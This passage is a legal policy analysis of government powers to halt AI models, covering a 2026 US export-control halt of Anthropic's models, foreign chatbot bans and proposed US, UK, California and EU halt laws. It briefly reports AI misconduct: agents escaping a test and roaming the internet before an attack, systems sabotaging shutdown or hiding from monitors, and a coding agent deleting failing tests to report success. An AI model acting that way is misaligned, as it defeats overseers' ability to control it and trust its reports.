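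Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a regulation requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, China, Russia and a few others, but Lutnick cited the regulation to restrict access for Canadians and Germans as well.

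Lawyers mainly questioned whether using a model is an export. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and that advice is still on its website.

A separate rule covers foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to them counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. If a French engineer in California reads the blueprints of a controlled machine, that counts as an export to France. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a release has to reveal the technology itself, and that potential access is not enough under Commerce's own rules. A person chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

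In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce does not yet have that power. The bill is some evidence of this, but legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency may already have.

One reasonable reply for the government is that access can leak the technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. A laborious route to the technology therefore does not seem to count under the rule.

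Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build items such as tools for cyberattacks. This reading avoids the problem of what counts as a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it fits the letter badly, because Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

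Rozenshtein still found the authority plausible. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The government has to stretch the meaning of "export" to make its case, as it did with "regulate" to justify its failed tariffs.

Export law fits model weights much better, since sending them abroad would be an export on almost any reading. But export law gives Commerce no obvious way to prevent American staff from training a dangerous model, running it internally or offering it to American customers, which a halt order may also need to do. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that models whose weights are already public have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody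 can contain their spread.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence showed a military intelligence risk, whether other models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Several questions asked what criteria Commerce would use to withdraw the licence requirement, how long that would take, and who would decide.

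A good halt law would answer most of these questions in advance. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other departments and public notice. Kessler told the House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, and that this one had not. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, therefore did not have to approve it.

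Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, brought the lawsuit, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. The company had been building its products with Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI for even a few weeks may never catch up, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

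Few critics of the order mentioned that Legion had limited grounds for challenging it. The U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from the general statute that lets people ask a court to overturn an agency's arbitrary decision. A challenger mainly has to argue that officials went beyond the export statute or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Like a publisher during an emergency, Legion could not simply object that the order was excessive, though its right to free speech remained in force.

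No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Legion could perhaps have asked for a ruling anyway, as Sloan did over the lapsed trading suspensions, but a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for more litigation.

Anthropic did not bring the lawsuit, although it was worth almost $1 trillion and could easily afford to. It chose to comply and negotiate. It had just filed confidentially to go public, and a long fight with the government would have frightened investors. A rich developer may have more to lose from a lawsuit than a poor one, so a halt law should also let customers challenge an order.

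### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington the weekend after the order, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that standard. If the government had made that standard the written condition for lifting the order, the order might never have ended.

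The government first eased the halt on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model. The partial return also shows that a regulator can ease a halt in stages, which India's government felt unable to do with its national emergency in 1967.

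On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented Legion, lists three commitments by Anthropic in Lutnick's final letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, promising the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, quick warnings about serious flaws, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard.

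Most of these promises have little to do with the flaw that prompted the order. The FAA's conditions for the 737 MAX concerned that aircraft, whereas Anthropic's commitments extend to models it has not built yet. A developer losing customers every day cannot easily refuse such requests, and a regulator that has not said what would end its order can ask for almost anything. Some of the promises may still be good policy, and Anthropic may not have minded making them, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years.

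The final letter also allows Commerce to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". Trump's June executive order on AI had ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not take part. OpenAI, at the government's request and without a letter, at first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

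### Scoring the June order

| | What the order had | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official's finding of risk, under rules written for other purposes | Poor |
| Published reasons | None from Commerce; the press obtained the letters | Very poor |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | None |
| Review | No outside check required, most ordinary court challenges excluded, no ruling | Poor |
| Ending | Eased in stages and lifted after 18 days, on privately negotiated terms | Fair |

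Despite its bad design, the order ended sooner than most better-designed ones. The 737 MAX was grounded for 616 days under an order that had published reasons and could be challenged in court. The AI order ended sooner mostly because of pressure. Anthropic was losing business, foreign politicians were calling for their countries to stop relying on American AI, and, as Rozenshtein noted at the time, a long ban could have damaged confidence in an industry the government wanted to promote. The repair was also quick, since a software filter takes less time to build and test than a flight-control system.

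Legislators can't rely on that pressure next time. A small developer with few customers and no foreign allies might wait months for an official to respond, and the law would set no deadline. Anthropic itself holds that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several of the bills introduced afterwards are attempts to create such a process.

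### Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

Other governments have used privacy and internet law to restrict AI services. In three of the four cases, the service also came back online.

| Order | Main published reason | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Unlawful use of personal data | 29 days | OpenAI met published conditions |
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | Inadequate answers about personal data | Apparently still in force | Nothing so far |
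| Indonesia, Grok (2026) | Sexual images made without consent | 22 days | Written commitments from X |
| Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Sexual images made without consent | 12 days | New safeguards |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how their data was used, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

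Within two weeks the Garante published a list of requirements for OpenAI, most of them due by the end of April. The company had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. The Garante gave it more time to build a proper age-check system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Of these AI orders, this one came closest to having a real rescission condition, and it worked much as one would hope because OpenAI knew the requirements and met them.

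Most of those conditions, however, concerned notices and forms, which are easy to change and check. The accuracy condition was harder. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people inside the model and offered to delete the information instead, which the Garante accepted for the time being. For a regulator worried about a model's dangerous skills, almost all the conditions would be hard in this way.

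In January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. It doesn't appear to have lifted the order since. Setting conditions for a company's return only works if the company wants to return. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so Italians could keep running the model on their own computers despite the order.

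In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent formal notices to xAI and to X, the social network that carries Grok. It judged their answers inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Sending notices first was fairer than giving a 90-minute ultimatum, and the harm was already publicly visible. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February and warned that it could block Grok again. Users could get round both blocks with a VPN.

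These five episodes show that a government can get a hosted model switched off, sometimes within hours, and that a developer that wants to return to the market will usually change something to do so. We can't tell whether any of the halts prevented serious harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. These are also only the cases that became public. If a developer quietly delays a model at an official's request, there may be no order to count.

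The five orders are least informative about expiry and renewal. None had a fixed end date, so no official had to decide whether to renew one. None involved a danger that the developer tried and failed to fix. An order responding to such a danger would have to last much longer, and commercial pressure to lift it would grow while the model remained just as dangerous.

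## What the proposed AI emergency laws say

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department halted Anthropic's models, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create a federal power to halt AI systems, the FRONTIER Act and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and was still pending in a House committee in early September. The British government has rejected a similar power, and California's governor has recommended one. Of the powers compared here, only the European Union's is already law.

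### The FRONTIER Act: a provisional order, then a final one

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving someone help that is not publicly available with a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

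This is far more specific than India's old ground of "internal disturbance", but the word "imminent" adds little. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires only the risk, not the harm, to be near. If a model could foreseeably help someone make a pathogen in the next five years, the risk already exists, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, as the D.C. Circuit did with "emergency" in the Campbell power plant case.

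The Secretary must start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too urgent, but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue a second one against the same conduct unless the facts are "materially different", which is close to the rule the Supreme Court applied to trading suspensions in Sloan.

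To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. This gives the department a reason not to publish methods, because without them no assessment is required. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding.

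Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift all or part of the order once the developer meets those conditions, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground protects developers from impossible conditions, such as the reported demand in June for safeguards that nobody could bypass. A developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

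Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the halted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model.

### Hearings, courts and exclusivity

A developer has 10 days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide the case within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception for classified intelligence. Detainees in India in 1976 had no such right to see the evidence. But the Secretary, whose department issued the order, chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

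Under the bill, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. The exception doesn't clearly cover a developer who accepts the law but argues that a particular order violates free speech.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a timetable within 10 days and move as fast as it can, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force unless the court pauses it. The court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that favours the government. The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, but in court the developer has to show what the Secretary did wrong. Even so, the developer would have more legal recourse than Anthropic had in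 June, because export law excludes most challenges of this kind.

Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary has to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, so a provisional halt could run for its full 45 days without any official announcement.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an agency used another law for that purpose, its order would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. This rule is a direct response to the June halt, but it covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. An official who claimed to be worried about espionage could still try to use export controls.

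### The AI Kill Switch Act: power after an incident

The rival bill in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident is covered if, outside testing, an AI system has sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hidden something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

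A court can verify an incident more easily than a prediction, so this trigger should be harder to abuse. But the government has to wait for an incident before it can act. If testers found that a model could design a pathogen, the Secretary could not use this power to stop its release.

In another respect the trigger is very broad, because an AI system can meet it by pursuing an unintended goal, even if it does no harm. A coding agent that deleted failing tests to report success might qualify. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a court should strike down a total shutdown over something so minor, but the bill lets the Secretary decide first what is proportionate.

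It's unclear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because they escaped from a structured test. The bill excludes red-teaming (a search for a system's flaws), which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. The government could argue that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the open internet. OpenAI could reply that it was still structured testing.

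The bill is weakest on how an order ends, because it sets no expiry date and no conditions for rescinding the order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as refused. The request does not pause the order. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, but only within 60 days of the order. If it repaired its model on day 61, it would have no way under the bill to get the order lifted. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

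However, this bill prepares for a halt better than the FRONTIER Act does. The Secretary must require companies to be able to cut off particular users, and must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A halted company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and warn its users. These duties would complement the FRONTIER Act's procedure, because a precisely drafted order is of little use if the developer can only switch everything off.

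### Britain's "last-resort powers" and why the government refused them

Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations that let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise a computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life.

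The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but Parliament would not have to vote. The shutdown would have no expiry date. Before restarting, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Even then, the minister would not have to allow the restart.

The amendment gives the High Court wide powers to cancel or vary requirements and order compensation, which neither American bill mentions. But the clause seems to have a gap, because the right to apply to the High Court covers action the minister takes against suspected offences, such as ignoring the regulations. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order would apparently have to rely on ordinary judicial review, a weaker remedy than the one available to an operator that disobeyed. The drafters can hardly have intended this.

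Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, argued that the amendment's power would help if someone used British data centres for cyberattacks, or if a developer was building superintelligent AI on British soil. The amendment would suit the first case but probably not cover the second, because it applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A developer could avoid that definition by keeping a superintelligent system entirely in-house.

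Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords also called for emergency shutdown powers in September 2026. The Cabinet Office replied on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Its main argument was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they remained available or other countries developed them, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Hale (2026) covered the refusal under a blunter headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

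Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the decision understandable. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country cannot operate an AI off switch without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure. Parliament had not yet voted on the proposal at that point.

The government's argument is strong for a model running on American servers. Britain could block a foreign website, but the developer could keep training the model and attackers abroad could keep using it against British targets. The argument is much weaker for a British data centre taking part in an attack, because shutting it down would stop that part of the attack even if the same model kept running in other countries. An amendment limited to systems operating in Britain would have been harder to refuse. Kelly raises a different objection,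 that a switch would not reduce British companies' reliance on foreign technology. Shutting down a foreign model they depend on would hurt them whichever government ordered it.

On 19 October the government then tabled its own amendment, intended to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says a new clause from that month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspecting a model is easier to justify than shutting it down, but a foreign company can refuse either. The government had seen this problem with a kill switch and would need to address it for its own clause too.

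### California, the European Union and Amodei's plan

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, then revived the idea in a September 2026 order to state agencies (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Companies would have to develop shutdown protocols and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, pending court review. Early court review would fix the worst gap in the FRONTIER Act. The announcement does not define an emergency or specify how long a shutdown could last, so legislators would still have to write those provisions, which have mattered most in other countries.

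The state would also have a standby power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This would limit a kind of research rather than a single product. To enforce the cap, officials would need to see what a company was doing internally and decide how much human involvement put research outside it. For example, a developer could have one engineer approve each step and say that the process still had human input.

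The FRONTIER Act could interfere with California's plan. Its last section bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, an existing California safety law, among the section's targets. A state power to order a shutdown seems to fall outside all three areas, and the rule that makes section 8 exclusive binds only federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to halt a model but lose much of the information it would need to decide when to use it.

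In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the provider can be fined for not complying. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises in June came out of a similar negotiation, but no statute governed it. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction. It is part of the Act's ordinary enforcement and is not worded as an emergency power.

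Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out another approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He wants outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay would not require an emergency declaration and would end automatically. Amodei opposes a general pause, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause bill.

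### The texts beside India's rules

The table compares the three most detailed proposals with India's national emergency as it has stood since the 1978 reform.

| | India since the 1978 reform | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, external aggression or armed rebellion, actual or imminent | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
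| Who decides | President, on the Cabinet's written decision | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A minister |
| Legislature's role | Must approve within a month | Receives the order within three days | Receives a report | Receives a report within seven days, then a debate if possible |
| First time limit | One month, or six months from approval | 45 days, then 90 | None | None |
| Renewal | Two-thirds vote in both houses | Fresh finding by the Secretary | Not needed | Not needed |
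| Duty to end it | If the lower house votes to end it | If conditions are met or the risk has passed | None | None |
| Courts | Probably able to review, but untested | Final orders only, with a narrow exception | Petition within 60 days | High Court, though perhaps not for the shutdown itself |
| Effect on rights | Can suspend Article 19 and others | None suspended | None suspended | None suspended |

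India uses votes in its legislature to stop an emergency from dragging on. The FRONTIER Act instead requires the Secretary to find, based on evidence, that the model is still dangerous, but does not require anyone else's agreement. The other two proposals require neither a legislative vote nor such a finding.

The FRONTIER Act's approach is better suited to a technical danger. Members of parliament can judge a war from the news but would struggle to judge whether a model can still find flaws in banking software. However, a renewal needs only current facts, not new ones, so a Secretary could sign much the same finding every three months, as the energy secretary has done with the Campbell plant. Requiring a licensed outside tester to support each renewal would make this harder, and the bill already creates such testers for other purposes.

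### How long each power could last

The FRONTIER Act's time limits are compatible, but they leave little time to spare. If a developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40. The provisional order would normally lapse seven days after the decision, but the 45-day limit cuts this to five, so the Secretary has five days to issue a final order.

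If the Secretary issues it on the last possible day, the halt can last 135 days before the first renewal. Each renewal adds up to 90:

*maximum length in days = 135 + 90 × number of renewals*

The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. Three renewals would extend a halt to 405 days, and six would extend it to 675 days, longer than the grounding of the 737 MAX.

Keeping a model halted for five years would take a final order and 19 renewals, for a total of 20 findings by the Secretary. Keeping an Indian emergency in force that long would take ten votes in each house. Under the AI Kill Switch Act or the UK amendment, a single order could last five years without further review.

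The FRONTIER Act's timetable could also let a dangerous model return to the market because of a missed deadline. If the Secretary missed the hearing deadline by a week, the provisional order would lapse on day 45. The Secretary could not then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order in force. A new provisional order would require materially different facts, and the model would be just as dangerous as before. The same thing could happen if the Secretary renewed a final order a day late. A developer could make a missed hearing deadline more likely by requesting its hearing at the last moment.

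The ban on repeat orders is still worth having, because officials without one have issued order after order, as with Kashmir's internet restrictions and the SEC's trading suspensions. A simple fix would be to let a judge extend a provisional order once, for perhaps two weeks, if the Secretary had a good reason for needing more time.

### The June halt under each text

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick halted Anthropic's models from 12 to 30 June 2026 over a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The table shows what would have happened if each text had been in force and an official had tried to issue the same order on 12 June.

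| | Grounds for an order? | Latest lapse without a further decision | Who could have ended it by 30 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual order | Risk of military use abroad | Never | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly | 27 July | Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Never | Homeland Security Secretary or the D.C. Circuit |
| UK amendment | Probably not | Never | The minister or a court |
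| India's emergency clause | No | 12 July | The President or the lower house |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would first have had to determine that the models presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A flaw that gave users help with cyber weapons could qualify, but he would have had to connect it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic would have replied that other models could give the same help. The bill is unclear on whether this matters. It counts only help that is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic. But it excludes publicly accessible information only if a substantially similar version exists somewhere other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model, which suggests that availability from rival models doesn't count. Congress should settle the point, because developers will raise it in almost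 every case.

Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw and be heard, or explain in writing why the danger could not wait. The 90-minute ultimatum would hardly have counted as a chance to fix the flaw. In his order, he would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision and state what would end it.

The dates are less reassuring, because the whole 18-day halt would have fitted inside the provisional stage. Congress would have received the order by 15 June, and Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. Even if it had asked on the first day, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide. Until he issued a final order, courts could have heard only a challenge to the Act itself. Lutnick would never have had to make the full written finding, submit it to a court or publish his original order.

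The right to apply for rescission would have helped Anthropic most. If the company had applied on 13 June, it would have been entitled to an answer by 27 June, three days before the controls ended. It might also have promised less to get the controls lifted, since the bill makes rescission depend on the danger and not on cooperation on future models.

Lutnick could perhaps have avoided all of this by using export law again. In his letter, he cited the risk of foreign military use, and section 8 rules out using other laws only for imminent catastrophic risks. Anthropic could have argued that the reported flaw was a substantial part of his real reason, and David Sacks's public account would have supported that argument. But Anthropic would have had to sue to establish this, and in June it chose not to.

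The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given the government no power in this case. Amazon's researchers had found a flaw, but nothing on the public record shows that either model had resisted a shutdown, escaped or caused large losses. The Act also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from "such technology", which could mean AI in general or a particular model. Anthropic earned far more than that from AI in general, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and had earned nothing in 2025. If a court chose the narrower reading, the Act would not apply to any new model in its first months.

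If the Homeland Security Secretary had issued an order anyway, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask for reconsideration and until 11 August to petition the D.C. Circuit. The order would have had no end date. The UK government could not have used the power in the UK amendment, because its first condition requires a compromised network. A flaw in a chatbot's safeguards would not have met any of the grounds in India's clause.

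### Arguments over the drafting

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its limits on government intervention. Policy Gradients praises it for having independent specialists check developers, while the Commerce Department sets standards for those specialists and steps in only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Regulators cannot test every model themselves, and a power reserved for rare cases should do less damage to ordinary business.

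The Secretary might also fail to act when action is needed. Section 8 allows the Secretary to intervene but doesn't require the Secretary to halt even an obviously dangerous model. An independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years have to hire one. Smaller developers must report serious incidents to the department, but no rule requires anyone there to tell the Secretary. The Secretary appoints the new under secretary who receives these reports. The bill could easily require the Secretary to explain in writing any decision not to act on a verifier's warning, which would give Congress a record of mistaken inaction as well as mistaken action.

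The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. The sponsors probably wanted to protect small developers from gradually expanding regulation. But training methods keep improving, so a later developer may reach the same dangerous capability with less computing power. The Secretary could not halt such a model under section 8 if its training stayed below the threshold.

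Because section 8 is exclusive, the government's cybersecurity agency could not order a developer to stop a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, even if the model had escaped and was breaking into hospital computer systems. The agency could help the hospitals, but it would have to persuade the Commerce Department to issue the order. This is a drawback during an attack, but a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and a single decision-maker is less confusing than several agencies issuing contradictory orders. The arrangement could work if the agencies agreed in advance how to request an order, but the bill does not require them to.

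As drafted, the bill keeps courts out for the first 45 days, so a developer with a good case might lose six weeks of sales before a judge could hear it. The strongest reason for this rule is that a judge who misunderstood the evidence could release a dangerous model within hours, and nobody could undo the harm. But the bill already prevents a lawsuit from automatically pausing a final order. If it applied the same rule to provisional orders, a court could examine the order while the model stayed offline.

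## Arguments over whether the comparison with AI holds

The AI bills borrow their time limits and requirements for fresh findings from emergency law, which governments developed for wars and riots. A frontier model resembles a war in some of the ways that matter for drafting these bills, but not all.

### Acting before there is proof

A regulator who sees an AI system breaking into hospitals cannot wait for a full investigation, just as a government under attack cannot. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people, and that governments have no way to stop several companies at once. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days in the incident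 that ended with the attack on Hugging Face.

Those four days only partly support the case for speed. If nobody had noticed the agents during that time, even a minister able to sign an order in ten minutes could not have acted before the fifth day. A duty to monitor systems and report escapes within hours might have helped more, and it requires no emergency power.

The need for speed justifies only the first emergency order. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes might have had a shared cause, then had 20 months to investigate. By the second or third renewal, a regulator has had time to collect evidence and can no longer cite urgency.

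The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that officials are no more likely to misjudge the balance between security and liberty in an emergency than at other times. They conclude that judges should defer to the executive, which acts faster and knows more. *The Executive Unbound* (2010), also by Posner and Vermeule, argues that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do. The June halt gives their argument some support, since the order had almost no legal limits and ended within three weeks, largely under commercial and political pressure.

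The case for deferring to the executive in an emergency depends on the executive having better information, but with a frontier model the developer often knows more. The government has the intelligence reports in a war, whereas the developer has the model's training records, test results and usage logs. The Commerce Department acted after a warning from Amazon, so a judge who deferred to the department might in effect have been deferring to Amazon. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls it "the very definition of capture" when companies' unvalidated claims decide public outcomes. Deference is easier to defend when the government has better information, for example about which foreign army is using a model.

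### Whether rules written in advance can work

Officials who lack a suitable power tend to stretch one that doesn't fit. Two years before the June halt, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, listed the American statutes an administration might use to control AI without new legislation. They expected further use of export controls and thought further use of IEEPA, later the basis for the failed tariffs, was possible. They also found a section of a 1934 communications law that allows the government to seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency. This might cover computers and servers, but they thought its use unlikely. In their view, a government should not normally create a licensing scheme for a major technology by executive decision alone. Unless Congress legislates, a future administration that wants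 to act quickly will have only these same statutes to use.

*Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a related case for building government capacity now, while nobody knows how capable or dangerous future systems will be.

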